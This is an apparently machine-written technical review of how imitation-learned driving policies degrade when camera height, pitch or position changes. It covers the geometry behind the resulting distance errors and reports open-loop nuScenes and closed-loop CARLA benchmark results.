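# Sensitivity of imitation-learned driving policies to camera height, camera pitch and weather

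## How imitation learning, camera mounting and driving scores work

A driving policy turns camera images into steering and speed commands or into a path for the car to follow. The most common way to build one is imitation learning. Engineers record what a human driver does, or what a program with detailed information about the scene does in a simulator, and train a neural network to produce the same output from the camera images. The recordings usually come from cars with cameras mounted in the same places, and they cover a limited range of weather. The policy may therefore drive worse, or fail, when the camera sits higher or points further down, or when darkness, rain or glare alters the image, even if a person could still understand the scene from that image. How serious this weakness is depends a good deal on how far cameras move on real cars and on what the published scores measure.

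### Learning by copying

Older self-driving systems use a chain of separately designed modules for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with a network trained as a whole, from sensor input to driving output. The term is used loosely. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) applies it to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) also includes systems that detect objects or draw maps as intermediate steps, provided that those steps are trained to improve the final plan.

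Behaviour cloning is the plain supervised form of imitation learning. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *TransFuser*, write out its objective for a policy that drives in simulation. An expert drives and leaves behind a dataset D of pairs, each with an observation X and the path W that the expert then took. Training searches for the policy π that solves

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,W)\sim D}\big[L(W,\pi(X))\big]$$

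Training adjusts the network to minimize the difference L between the policy's output and the expert's action, averaged over all the recorded moments. TransFuser outputs four points on the road ahead, and L is the sum of their distances from the expert's points along the two axes of the ground. A conventional controller turns the points into steering, throttle and brake. Policies that output these commands directly are trained the same way, but with a different L. For example, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) squares the steering error and adds similar terms for throttle and brake.

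The objective has no term for the camera. If every image in D comes from a lens 1.6 metres above the road, as in Kieto's simulated car, one policy might learn how roads are laid out while another learns only which patch of pixels goes with which steering angle. Both can reach the same low average loss, in which case the objective scores them equally.

The average also covers only situations that the expert's own driving produced. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of an expert who always keeps near the centre of the road, so the training data contain no examples of coming back from the edge. When the policy drives, a small error puts the car slightly to one side, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, and the next error is likely to be larger. Kieto's policy acts 20 times a second, or 1,200 times a minute. A known bound allows the policy's total penalty for poor driving to exceed the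 expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the number of decisions. This is a worst case, and Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision on a road with no other traffic.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Moving the camera causes one even before the policy makes a mistake, because the images are unfamiliar from the first frame. Any errors that follow then compound as usual.

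### From one image to steering, or from several cameras to a path

The simplest design takes one forward-facing image and returns a steering angle. ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's early neural network, steered a car along public roads from camera and radar images, and in 2016 NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same with a much larger network and a camera alone. Later versions add a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", because the same view of a junction can call for different actions. These networks receive no information about where the camera is mounted. They have to learn from the training examples how positions in the image map to positions on the road, and that mapping is the same in every example.

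A multi-camera planner instead combines images from cameras all round the car into a 3D or top-down representation, often called a bird's-eye view, that locates lanes and other road users in metres relative to the car. It plans in that space and outputs a path as a series of future positions. Guan and colleagues name UniAD, which trains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction together with planning, and VAD, which represents the scene as line segments and objects instead of a dense grid. They note that paths have become the dominant output in research, partly because one can check a path against the drivable area before a controller follows it.

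Such a planner needs the camera configuration to place a pixel's content in the space around the car. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the planner as a function of the recent images and the full camera configuration. In principle, whoever moves the camera can supply the new position. But if the training data contain only one configuration, both the images and the position values will differ from those in training, and supplying the new values may not help.

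Some policies fit neither description well. TransFuser combines three camera views into one 132-degree image and adds a top-down lidar scan, and the network learns how the two correspond.

### Intrinsics, extrinsics and real mountings

Two sets of numbers describe a camera on a car. The intrinsics are the properties of the lens and sensor, such as focal length, that determine which direction in the world lands on which pixel. The extrinsics are the camera's position and its orientation relative to the vehicle, which consists of yaw (left or right), roll (a sideways lean) and pitch (up or down). The parts of position that matter most here are height above the road and forward shift (movement along the vehicle's length, which some papers call a depth change). According to NVIDIA's *Feature-based Camera Self-Calibration*, for conventional driver-assistance software, pitch and yaw are crucial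 for lane-holding, pitch and roll matter for estimating distance, and height is crucial for mapping road markings.

The camera rig, the set of cameras with their positions, angles and lenses, varies with the vehicle. A windscreen camera sits higher above the road in a van than in a saloon, and for this reason Garmin's *Setting the Camera Placement* (2024) has dashboard camera owners choose between "Normal" and "Tall". Installation mistakes matter too. The fitting instructions for the *comma four*, a driver-assistance device that owners stick to the windscreen themselves, warn that the car will not centre properly in its lane if the mount is off-centre. This shows that a mounting error can cause a driving error, although the error here is sideways rather than in height or pitch.

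Factory-fitted cameras vary less, though Audi's *Calibration*, a workshop text, lists tolerances in the holder, the windscreen and the vehicle's manufacture as causes of deviation. Position is easier to control than pitch. According to NVIDIA's *Self-Calibration*, factories are expected to reproduce position to within millimetres, but temperature and mechanical stress can cause later drift. Tesla's *Camera* (2026), a service procedure, describes a pitch check in which the technician places a strip of tape in front of the car and checks where it appears in the image. If the tape falls outside a set band, the technician fits a new mounting plate that allows the pitch to be adjusted.

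The car's body also moves on its springs. The nose rises under acceleration and dips under braking, and a heavy load tilts the car for the whole journey. Moran, Periera and colleagues (2021), in *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications*, used height sensors at the four wheels to work out the actual positions of a test car's cameras. In the one scene with printed figures, the front camera had sunk while the rear one had risen by 7 millimetres. Movements of this order can matter to software that calculates distance from geometry. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) cites earlier work that found distance errors above 10 percent at moderate pitch angles. A learned policy may be more or less sensitive.

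The published tests use much larger displacements. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *VR-Drive*, and Hashimoto and colleagues also use it. Its five conditions tilt the camera 5 degrees one way, tilt it 10 degrees the other way, raise it 1.0 metre, lower it 0.7 metres, or shift it 1.0 metre along the car.

| What the figure describes | Pitch | Height or position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
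| Largest initial error that self-calibration software accepts | under 5° | under 10 mm | NVIDIA |
| Error left in the estimate after self-calibration | under 0.2° | under 3 cm (height) | NVIDIA |
| Band in the workshop check | 4° wide | no figure | Tesla |
| Suspension movement, front camera, one scene | 1.4° | 11 mm | Moran and colleagues |
| Benchmark for driving policies | 5° and 10° | 0.7 m and 1.0 m | Cho and colleagues |

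The benchmark's smallest pitch change is roughly the largest misalignment that the tolerance allows. A 5-degree tilt is an extreme installation error, and 10 degrees is well beyond anything in the other rows. The benchmark's height changes fall entirely outside the range in the other rows. Lowering a camera by 0.7 metres moves it more than sixty times as far as the suspension did in Moran's example, and only a different vehicle or mounting position would plausibly do that. On these figures, a "small" change is a degree or two of pitch and at most a few centimetres of height. The figures come from specifications and a single measured scene, so they give the order of magnitude but are little help in estimating how often each deviation occurs on the road.

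Self-calibration corrects the extrinsics, the numbers that describe the camera's position and orientation, but it doesn't move the camera, so these deviations remain. A planner that takes extrinsics as input can use the corrected numbers directly. A network that maps one image to steering does not take them as input, so they affect its output only if engineers first use them to alter the image.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

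*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one in which the policy predicts a path from recorded driving and its predictions don't change what comes next. If the policy plans to swerve left at a junction where the human drove straight on, the next image still shows the road from the human's position. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, so if it steers half a metre too far to the left, the next image shows the road from that position and the policy has to recover.

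Open-loop tests replay both the images and the other road users from a recording. In a typical closed-loop test, a simulator generates the images and a program controls the other traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines simulated images with replayed traffic, so the policy can drive freely among cars that do not react to it.

In a simulator, researchers can change the camera height and render the new view directly. A real recording shows the scene only from where the camera was, so open-loop tests of new camera positions on real data depend on novel view synthesis, which renders the recorded scene as a displaced camera would have seen it. Any flaws in the rendering can affect the test results.

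Most of the closed-loop work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with two towns and 18 combinations of weather and light. Users can set the weather and the number, position and orientation of the cameras, which makes the simulator convenient for studying both camera placement and weather. Much of the open-loop work uses nuScenes, a dataset of real driving with camera, laser and radar recordings, maps and labelled objects. Its cars carry six cameras, one facing forward, one back and four to the sides. The viewpoint benchmark of Cho and colleagues consists of re-rendered nuScenes scenes.

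### What the scores count

L2 error is the average distance in metres between the positions a policy predicts and those the recorded car later occupied. If three predicted points lie 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres from the recorded ones, the L2 error is 0.6 metres. Collision rate is the percentage of predicted paths that would hit something in the recorded scene. With the cameras in their original positions, the six camera-based planners that Hashimoto and colleagues compare have L2 errors between 0.48 and 0.72 metres and collision rates between 0.06 and 0.32 percent. An L2 error of 3.5 metres would be about the width of a lane. Low values on both scores are weak evidence that a policy can drive, because the policy doesn't control a car when either is measured.

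Closed-loop scores start from route completion, the percentage of a set route that the policy covers. A car that gets stuck for good after 1.2 kilometres of a 1.5-kilometre route scores 80 percent. The driving score then reduces this for infractions. In the version that Chitta and colleagues use, for N routes,

$$DS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,P_i$$

where R is the completion of route i and P is the product of the penalties that the policy collected there. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60, each collision with a fixed object by 0.65 and each red light run by 0.70. A policy that completes 80 percent of a route, hits one car and runs one red light therefore scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 33.6.

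Because the penalties multiply, very different kinds of driving can get similar scores. A camera-only version of TransFuser completed 95 percent of its routes on average but scored only 37, largely because it hit other vehicles. A policy that drove more cautiously after a camera change and stopped halfway could get a similar score with no collisions, so route completion and infractions are worth reading separately wherever a paper gives them. The expert program, which had access to the simulator's internal state, scored 77 on the same routes, so 100 is not the natural benchmark. TransFuser scored 47.3, with a reported spread of plus or minus 5.7 points, so an effect of two or three points from a slightly tilted camera would be hard to tell from chance without many repeated runs.

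Some papers instead report a success rate, but they define success differently. In the original experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, an episode succeeded if the car reached its goal within a time limit, even if it ignored traffic lights. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which follows the later CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, counts an episode as successful only if the car reaches the target without a safety-critical infraction. A policy that runs a red light but arrives on time therefore succeeds only under the first definition.

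## How camera height and pitch change what a policy infers

To stop behind a car or follow a bend, a policy must infer distances from pixels, explicitly or implicitly. On a road, the simplest cue is the image row where an object touches the ground, because nearer objects touch it lower in the image. The distance that a row corresponds to depends on the camera's height and pitch, so a policy that has learned this relation for one mounting will misjudge distances with another. The size of the error can be calculated with basic trigonometry.

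### The flat-road case

Take a flat, level road and a camera at height $h$ above it. A point on the road at distance $d$ lies below the horizontal by the angle

$$a=\arctan(h/d)$$

If the camera points downward by a pitch $p$, the point lies only $a-p$ below the direction in which the camera points. With a focal length of $f$ pixels, it appears

$$v=f\tan(a-p)$$

pixels below the image centre. Positive pitch means downward here. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023), in *GenDepth*, use an equivalent formula solved for distance, in which downward pitch is negative.

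Suppose that a policy learned to drive with the camera level and 1.5 metres up. In all its training images $v=1.5f/d$, so it can recover the distance from the row alone:

$$\hat d=\frac{1.5f}{v}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 30 metres away appears 50 pixels below the centre, and the rule correctly returns 30 metres. If the camera tilts down by one degree without anyone noticing, the same point appears 33 pixels below the centre and the rule returns 46 metres.

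| Camera | Point at 10 m: pixels below centre | Inferred distance | Point at 30 m: pixels below centre | Inferred distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 150 | 10.0 m | 50 | 30 m |
| Tilted 1° down | 132 | 11.3 m | 33 | 46 m |
| Tilted 1° up | 168 | 8.9 m | 68 | 22 m |
| Raised 10 cm | 160 | 9.4 m | 53 | 28 m |

A different focal length would change the pixel values but not the distances, provided that it stayed the same between training and use.

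The pitch error grows quickly with distance because perspective squeezes the far road into very few rows. The stretch from 10 to 20 metres covers 75 rows and the stretch from 30 to 40 metres fewer than 13, while a one-degree tilt shifts both by about 17. For a small pitch error in radians,

$$\hat d-d\approx\frac{d^2}{h}\,p$$

This gives an error of 1.2 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 10.5 metres at 30 metres, so tripling the distance makes the error nine times as large. The exact error also depends on the direction of tilt, which the approximation ignores. At 30 metres, tilting the camera down adds 16 metres to the estimated distance, while tilting it up removes 8. With the camera one degree down, any road more than 86 metres away appears above the row where the training images had the horizon, and the rule cannot be used to calculate a sensible distance for it.

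Camera height has a milder effect than pitch. Raising the camera from 1.5 to 1.6 metres multiplies every inferred distance by 1.5/1.6, so objects at any distance look 6 percent too close. A ten-centimetre change in height causes a larger error than a one-degree change in pitch only within five or six metres of the camera.

Pitch is therefore the main concern for the small movements of a real car. In the suspension example from Moran and colleagues, the 11 millimetres of height would shift a point at 30 metres by about 0.2 metres under the same rule, while the 1.4 degrees of pitch would shift it by 10 metres if the camera tilted up and by 29 metres if it tilted down. The viewpoint benchmark of Cho and colleagues uses larger tilts. A downward tilt of 5 degrees moves all road more than 17 metres away above the old horizon in the image, and a 10-degree tilt does the same beyond 8.5 metres. The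 rule then gives no distance for most of the road ahead, so the effect of a 1-degree tilt can't be estimated by dividing a policy's score under a 10-degree tilt by ten.

Errors of one degree or ten centimetres can easily escape notice. *GenDepth*, by Koledić's group, lists the height of the front camera in DDAD, a public driving dataset, as 1.56 metres. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024), published a year later, gives a height of 1.46 metres, re-estimated from the data. For another dataset, Argoverse, the two papers give pitches that differ by 1.1 degrees. Results also vary when careful people use good equipment. *FGSCalib* (2026) compares 43 sessions in which people aligned a camera with a laser scanner by hand, and 95 percent of the results fell within about 18 centimetres and 1.8 degrees of the average of the other sessions.

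### Why a tilt is easier to undo than a move

Software that knows how far a camera has tilted can reconstruct the original view almost completely. In the central column of the image, a downward tilt moves a pixel from $v$ to

$$v'=f\tan\!\big(\arctan(v/f)-p\big)$$

and the distance $d$ does not appear. For the whole image, Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020), in *Camera Pose Matters*, use the general form

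$$q'\sim K\,R\,K^{-1}q$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are the old and new pixel positions, each with a third coordinate of one added, $K$ is the intrinsic matrix, $R$ is the rotation, and $\sim$ means equal up to a scale factor. A near car and a distant building that share a pixel before the rotation still share one afterwards. *FGSCalib* reports that a rotation of 1.8 degrees moves a point in its cameras' images by 17 to 30 pixels "at any depth".

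A warp can correct the image except at its borders, where it cannot restore what has left the frame. If the camera tilts up by a degree, a strip of road about 20 pixels high drops out of the bottom of the picture. Zhao and colleagues, who rotate images to create extra training examples, fill such gaps by mirroring the neighbouring pixels.

Unlike a change of pitch, a change of height shifts each point by an amount that depends on its distance. Raising the camera by $\Delta h$ moves a point at distance $d$ down the image by $f\,\Delta h/d$ pixels. With the focal length used above, raising it by 10 centimetres gives a shift of 10 pixels at 10 metres, 3 pixels at 30 metres and nothing at the horizon. If a van 10 metres ahead has a window edge exactly level with the camera, that edge starts in the same image row as the horizon. After the camera is raised, the edge should be 10 pixels lower, while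 the horizon should not move. A warp that depends only on pixel position cannot do both.

On bare road, a simple vertical stretch of the image corrects for a change in camera height, because each row corresponds to one distance. The stretch fails for anything standing on the road, including the obstacles the car must avoid. A higher camera also records surfaces that objects hid from the lower one. Zhao and colleagues considered moving the virtual camera as well as rotating it, but moving it left holes where such surfaces should have appeared, so they used only rotations. Image warping therefore corrects for changes in pitch much better than changes in height.

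### From a wrong distance to wrong steering

A wrong distance also produces a wrong sideways position. A point at distance $d$ that appears $u$ pixels to the right of the image centre lies $du/f$ metres to the right of the camera, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, so a rule that overestimates the distance by 12 percent puts the point 12 percent too far to the side.

A simple steering law shows what this does to the car. Let the policy find the lane centre in the image row that it associates with a distance $L$, estimate its sideways position $\hat x$, and steer along the circular arc that leads there. The curvature of that arc, one divided by its radius, is

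$$\kappa=\frac{2\hat x}{L^2},\qquad \hat x=s\,x+b$$

where $x$ is the true sideways position of the point, $s$ is a scaling error and $b$ is a constant bias. Without any error, $s$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

On a straight road the car settles where the estimate is zero, at $x=-b/s$, so a constant bias shifts it to one side. A yaw error causes such a bias. *CaLiV* (2025), a paper on aligning laser scanners, notes that a one-degree yaw error displaces an object 100 metres away by nearly 2 metres. At 10 metres the displacement is 17 centimetres, so a policy that steers by the lane centre 10 metres ahead would drive that far off-centre.

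Pitch and height change $s$ instead. For a policy that looks 10 metres ahead, tilting the camera one degree down makes $s$ about 1.12, and raising it 10 centimetres makes $s$ about 0.94. On a straight road the car still settles in the middle, since a multiple of zero is zero, but it returns there more slowly when $s$ is below 1 and more sharply when $s$ is above 1. In the second case, it may start to weave if the steering responds with some delay.

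On a bend, the scaling error makes the car drive away from the lane centre. The rule misjudges both the distance to the lane centre and its sideways position, and together these errors make the bend look gentler or tighter than it is. With the camera pitched one degree down, a bend with a radius of 100 metres looks like one of 112 metres. The car turns too little and drifts outward until its offset from the lane centre is large enough to make up the difference. The calculated offset is about 5 centimetres if the policy looks 10 metres ahead, but nearly 0.9 metres if it looks 30 metres ahead. Raising the camera 10 centimetres moves the car inward, by about 4 centimetres at the shorter look-ahead distance and 32 centimetres at the longer one. The same small mounting error can therefore be harmless or serious depending on which part of the image a policy relies on, and a test on straight roads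 would miss most of the effect.

Braking depends directly on distance. A car travelling at 15 metres per second must decelerate at a constant 3.75 metres per second squared to stop within 30 metres. If the policy infers a distance of 46 metres instead, it starts braking at 2.4 metres per second squared. The error shrinks as the car gets closer, so the policy can still stop in time, but only by braking harder later.

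These figures assume a flat road, a car that follows the commanded arc exactly and immediately, and a policy that applies an explicit formula to a single image row. A trained network draws on many parts of the image, and some of its errors may cancel, but it may also be more fragile than the formula. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained networks derived from PilotNet to steer a real car along Estonian rally tracks, using either camera images or images built from lidar returns. When they moved the input crop sideways by one pixel, the car took up a visibly different position on the road and struggled with certain turns. A pixel in their input covers about 0.35 degrees, which is only 6 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. Vertical shifts of a few pixels "clearly mattered" too. Tampuu and colleagues report these effects as impressions from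 the test drives, without measurements, so their results can't show whether the effects were larger than simple geometry predicts.

### Why the training loss does not penalise the fixed rule

The imitation loss has no term for the camera. If every recording comes from a camera mounted 1.5 metres high with zero pitch, a policy with those values built in therefore scores as well as one that estimates height and pitch from each image. Collecting more driving data with the same rig does not change this.

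On data from a single rig, a policy that uses the built-in constants may even reach a slightly lower loss than one that estimates pitch from the image, because such estimates are never exact. An error of only 0.2 degrees shifts a point at 30 metres by about 2 metres. Koledić and colleagues conclude something similar about networks that estimate distance. They write that with a fixed camera the model has "no incentive to directly estimate" height, pitch or focal length and learns the mapping from image row to distance instead.

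Camera pitch varies a little even on one car, because the car moves on its suspension and roads rise and fall. A rule based on a constant pitch therefore makes some errors during training, and the loss penalises them. Camera height varies by only a centimetre or so, which hardly matters. A network trained on one car will therefore probably learn some correction for pitch, at least over the small range in its training data, and almost none for height.

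Giving the network the camera's position as an extra input does not remove the problem. Koledić and colleagues trained on simulated images from many camera mountings and real images from only one. They found that the network learned to recognise the real images and ignore their camera values, because those values never changed.

Hashimoto and colleagues found the opposite failure in a planner trained on only one camera rig. When they moved the cameras one metre forward and supplied the correct new positions, the L2 error was 6.61 metres. When they kept the moved images but supplied the old, now incorrect positions, the error fell to 0.51 metres, almost the same as with unmoved cameras. Most of the error therefore came from position values absent from the training data rather than from the changed images. The position input was meant to make the planner robust, but it had become another input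 tied to the original mounting. The test was open-loop and covered only forward shift, but the argument does not depend on either condition.

### Do networks have better cues?

The objection to all this is that a network needn't use the row at all. It could recognise a car, know roughly how big cars are, and work out the distance from how big this one looks. An object of real size $S$ that spans $m$ pixels is at distance

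$$d=\frac{fS}{m}$$

which contains neither height nor pitch. Or the network could measure how far a point lies below the visible horizon instead of below the image centre. When the camera tilts, both shift together and the gap between them stays nearly the same. The horizon only solves half the problem, however, because the gap still depends on the camera's height.

In recordings from a single camera rig, these cues agree with the image row, so we cannot tell from the training loss which of them a network will use. Finding out requires an experiment in which the cues disagree.

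In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied MonoDepth, a distance-estimating network trained on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car in Germany. They pasted cars into test images at up to three times their original distance, changing their size, vertical position or both to match. The estimates were right when both changed, but slightly too long and more scattered when only the position changed. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size with its wheels in the same row of the image.

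Van Dijk and de Croon also tested whether MonoDepth's distance estimates accounted for camera pitch. They shifted the cropped area up and down to imitate a pitch change of 2 to 3 degrees either way. The horizon implied by the estimates moved by 71 percent of the true amount, compared with 60 percent for the natural variation in the recordings. This is consistent with the expected partial correction. If a policy corrected to the same degree, the point at 30 metres in the worked example would look 33 to 35 metres away after a one-degree downward tilt, instead of 46 metres without correction. Some error would remain, and van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that MonoDepth's estimated distances to obstacles changed with the tilt. They tested only one network on one dataset and did not vary camera height.

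Later experiments suggest that many other networks also use an object's row in the image to judge its distance, but seldom use the row alone. In *GenDepth*, Koledić and colleagues trained a network in CARLA with one camera and then changed one property at a time. Pitching the camera 10 degrees down or lowering it from 1.5 to 1.2 metres made the network misjudge the distances of the road and the objects on it, although the objects' outlines stayed correct. Stretching the image horizontally did not cause these errors. The errors were mostly in the direction expected if the network relied on the row, but they were inconsistent enough that the researchers concluded it also used other cues, which they could not identify.

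*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies how camera height affects networks that locate vehicles in 3D from one image. It proves that if a network's distance estimate decreases linearly as an object sits lower in the image, raising the camera makes the network underestimate distance and lowering it makes the network overestimate distance. One such detector, GUP Net, showed this pattern in CARLA, where its average error was −0.63 metres with the camera 0.76 metres higher than in training and +0.53 metres with the camera 0.70 metres lower.

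The average error is in the direction that the row rule predicts, but it is much smaller. If the camera was 1.5 metres high in training and was then raised by 0.76 metres, the rule, which assumes a flat road, would place an object 30 metres away about 10 metres too close. Larger errors may cancel out in the average, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the detector relied heavily on something else, most likely object size. Even so, raising the camera reduced the share of vehicles located accurately, by the stricter of two standards, from 54 to 7 percent. Supplying the true distances raised it to 39 percent, a larger improvement than correcting any other single property produced. A network that depends only partly on camera height can therefore still fail at a task that needs precision.

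Depth estimates based on object size may also be sensitive to camera height. In *GVDepth*, Koledić and colleagues built separate networks that estimated depth from either an object's size or its row in the image, gave the row-based networks the correct camera height and pitch, and tested them on datasets from other cars. When trained on Waymo, recorded from 2.15 metres up, and tested on KITTI, recorded from 1.66 metres, the size-based network had an average error of 18 percent, compared with 8 percent for the row-based one. From KITTI to Argoverse, where the cameras are at almost the same height, the size-based network had the lower error, at 11 percent against 15. Not every pair of datasets follows this pattern. The researchers attribute the Waymo result to the higher camera looking down on objects, which changes their apparent size. If so, the size cue, which seemed independent of the camera's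 mounting, partly depends on it through how objects appear in the training images.

The same paper offers some evidence that small camera movements do little harm. Estimating height and pitch separately for every frame, to account for the car's movement on its suspension, reduced the average error by at most 0.3 percentage points. The researchers caution that noise in these estimates may have hidden part of the benefit. But if ordinary suspension movement regularly caused errors like the 46 metres in the worked example, the improvement would likely have been larger.

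All of these networks are small by current standards, and newer ones hold more of the relevant information. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small added network could read six distance cues from the internal features of 20 large pretrained vision models. The cues included the horizon, the point where parallel lines appear to meet, and the relative size of objects. The more recent and larger models generally did better, though none did well on all six. A policy built on such a model could in principle find the horizon and correct for a tilt, but it may not, because fine-tuning on one rig still doesn't reward it for doing so.

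Some evidence suggests that increasing a model's size isn't enough to stop it from judging distance by vertical position. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can tell which of two objects is farther away. Many use vertical position as a shortcut and do worse when it conflicts with the true order. Apparent size misleads them in a similar way when the farther object is larger.

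These networks estimate distance rather than drive, so an imitation policy could be more or less sensitive to camera height and pitch than they are. Training penalizes a distance network for every error in distance, but it penalizes an imitation policy only when the error changes the path or the steering. Training therefore does less to make the policy's distance estimates accurate, but the policy may also need less accuracy, since it can hold a lane on a straight road with only a rough estimate of the distance ahead.

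## How much driving suffers when the camera is moved

A policy that misjudges distances may still hold its lane, so only tests of planned paths or of actual driving can show how much moving the camera harms driving. Most of the numbers come from the viewpoint benchmark of Cho and colleagues and a smaller closed-loop test they ran in CARLA. Both use only large displacements. For changes as small as those on real cars, the evidence is little more than a few remarks about one set of test drives.

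### Recorded scenes from new positions

Cho and colleagues took their five displacements from earlier work on bird's-eye-view segmentation, not from measurements of real mountings, which helps explain their size. They fitted a 3D reconstruction to each of the 150 nuScenes test sequences, which took more than eight hours per sequence, and rendered the new views from it. After inspecting the results, they dropped four poor-quality sequences, leaving 146. They label the two tilts +5 and −10 degrees but don't say which sign means downward.

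Three of the planners they tested are VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive describes the scene as a short list of objects and map elements, and DiffusionDrive produces a path by gradually removing noise from rough candidates. Hashimoto and colleagues later ran a fourth planner, World4Drive, on the same images. It learns without labelled objects and gives each pixel a 3D position, calculated from an estimated depth and the camera's extrinsics. All four had trained only on the original camera position. Each cell gives the L2 error and then the collision rate.

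| Camera change | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive | World4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 m, 0.22% | 0.61 m, 0.08% | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.48 m, 0.26% |
| Pitch +5° | 0.68 m, 0.28% | 0.66 m, 0.15% | 0.67 m, 0.11% | 0.83 m, 0.48% |
| Pitch −10° | 1.02 m, 0.88% | 0.96 m, 0.23% | 0.96 m, 0.24% | 0.64 m, 0.36% |
| Raised 1.0 m | 0.73 m, 0.47% | 0.87 m, 0.54% | 1.46 m, 0.81% | 1.06 m, 1.29% |
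| Lowered 0.7 m | 0.74 m, 0.22% | 1.01 m, 0.30% | 1.21 m, 0.20% | 5.01 m, 5.44% |
| Forward 1.0 m | 0.71 m, 0.26% | 1.27 m, 0.31% | 1.57 m, 0.41% | 7.10 m, 6.40% |

With the cameras a metre higher, DiffusionDrive's L2 error rises from 0.57 to 1.46 metres and its collision rate from 0.08 to 0.81 percent. Over the first second of the path alone, the L2 error triples, from 0.27 to 0.81 metres. The collision rates are based on few collisions. The usual nuScenes test has 6,019 samples, according to *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that process both images and language. With that many samples, 0.08 percent is about 5 colliding paths and 0.81 percent is nearly 50, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. But SparseDrive's rise from 0.08 to 0.15 percent at +5 degrees is only about four extra paths, which flaws in the rendering could explain.

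In one published example, the cars ahead have stopped at a traffic signal. With the camera at its original height, DiffusionDrive detects them and plans a safe path, but with the camera lowered, it misses them and plans a path into the car in front.

VAD's L2 error hardly changes when the cameras move up, down or forward, but its collision rate doubles with the cameras a metre higher, so a steady L2 error doesn't guarantee a safe path. Tilting the cameras by 10 degrees raises the L2 error to 1.02 metres and quadruples the collision rate. This is evidence against the possibility that VAD makes little use of the images and simply continues the car's current motion, as some planners that receive the car's speed and acceleration do. Perhaps VAD makes better use of the camera positions it receives than the others do, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

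The average L2 error over the five new camera positions is 0.78 metres for VAD, 0.95 for SparseDrive and 1.17 for DiffusionDrive. The order is reversed with the original cameras, so choosing among the three by standard L2 error would favour DiffusionDrive, which has the largest error once the cameras move.

Five degrees of pitch raised the L2 error of these three planners by at most 0.10 metres. A policy that relied only on the fixed relation between image row and distance would have done far worse. But the comparison is not quite fair, because in the tests by Hashimoto and colleagues, and presumably in the original ones, the planner receives the correct new extrinsics along with the new images. This is what happens when a carmaker moves the cameras and enters the new values. If a bracket slips and nobody notices, the planner receives the old values instead, and the benchmark does not test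 this case.

### The surprising cost of a forward shift

Of the five changes, moving the cameras a metre forward produces the largest L2 error for every planner in the table except VAD. By geometry alone, it should be the mildest change, because everything straight ahead comes one metre closer, whatever its distance. World4Drive's error is 7.10 metres, about twice the width of a lane, and a misjudgement of one metre can't plausibly account for it.

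When Hashimoto and colleagues paired the new images with the old camera positions in their own extension of World4Drive, they traced most of the error to the position values. The four side cameras mattered most. Restoring their old values reduced the error from 6.61 to 1.30 metres, while restoring those of the front and rear cameras reduced it only to 5.62. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive also perform worst under the forward shift, but nobody has repeated the swap on them, so their errors may have a different cause.

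The direction of the height change also matters, but its effect varies between planners. DiffusionDrive's L2 error is larger with the cameras raised, SparseDrive's is larger with them lowered, and World4Drive's is nearly five times as large with them lowered as with them raised. World4Drive's error also depends on its depth-estimating network. When Hashimoto and colleagues replaced only that network, the error with the cameras raised rose from 1.06 to 4.58 metres, while the error with the cameras in their original position rose only from 0.48 to 0.52. Two versions of a planner that perform about equally well on the standard test can therefore differ in error by several metres after the same camera displacement. We would expect this if training on a single camera rig does little to determine how a planner responds to other rigs.

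### Letting the policy drive in CARLA

Cho and colleagues ran their closed-loop test on a fifth of the routes in Town05 Short, a standard set of short CARLA routes. The policies included TCP, which drives from a single forward-facing camera, ST-P3, which builds a bird's-eye view from several cameras, and a baseline, the group's own planner without its measures against viewpoint change. The group used the trained networks that the developers of TCP and ST-P3 had released, without retraining them. It trained the baseline on recordings from seven other CARLA towns, with the cameras in their original position. Each table cell gives the driving score, followed by route completion in brackets.

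| Camera change | TCP | ST-P3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.73 (92.73) | 44.24 (100) | 76.47 (99.20) |
| Pitch +5° | 70.33 (80.33) | 41.00 (100) | 69.41 (89.60) |
| Pitch −10° | 4.65 (4.65) | 23.85 (100) | 45.65 (99.38) |
| Raised 1.0 m | 88.51 (88.51) | 25.83 (100) | 48.67 (100) |
| Lowered 0.7 m | 0.00 (0.00) | 28.60 (100) | 41.59 (86.76) |
| Forward 1.0 m | 91.11 (91.11) | 32.06 (100) | 35.95 (98.60) |

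TCP and ST-P3 learned from different data than the baseline did, so differences between columns may come from the training data as much as from the design. Comparing values within a column is safer.

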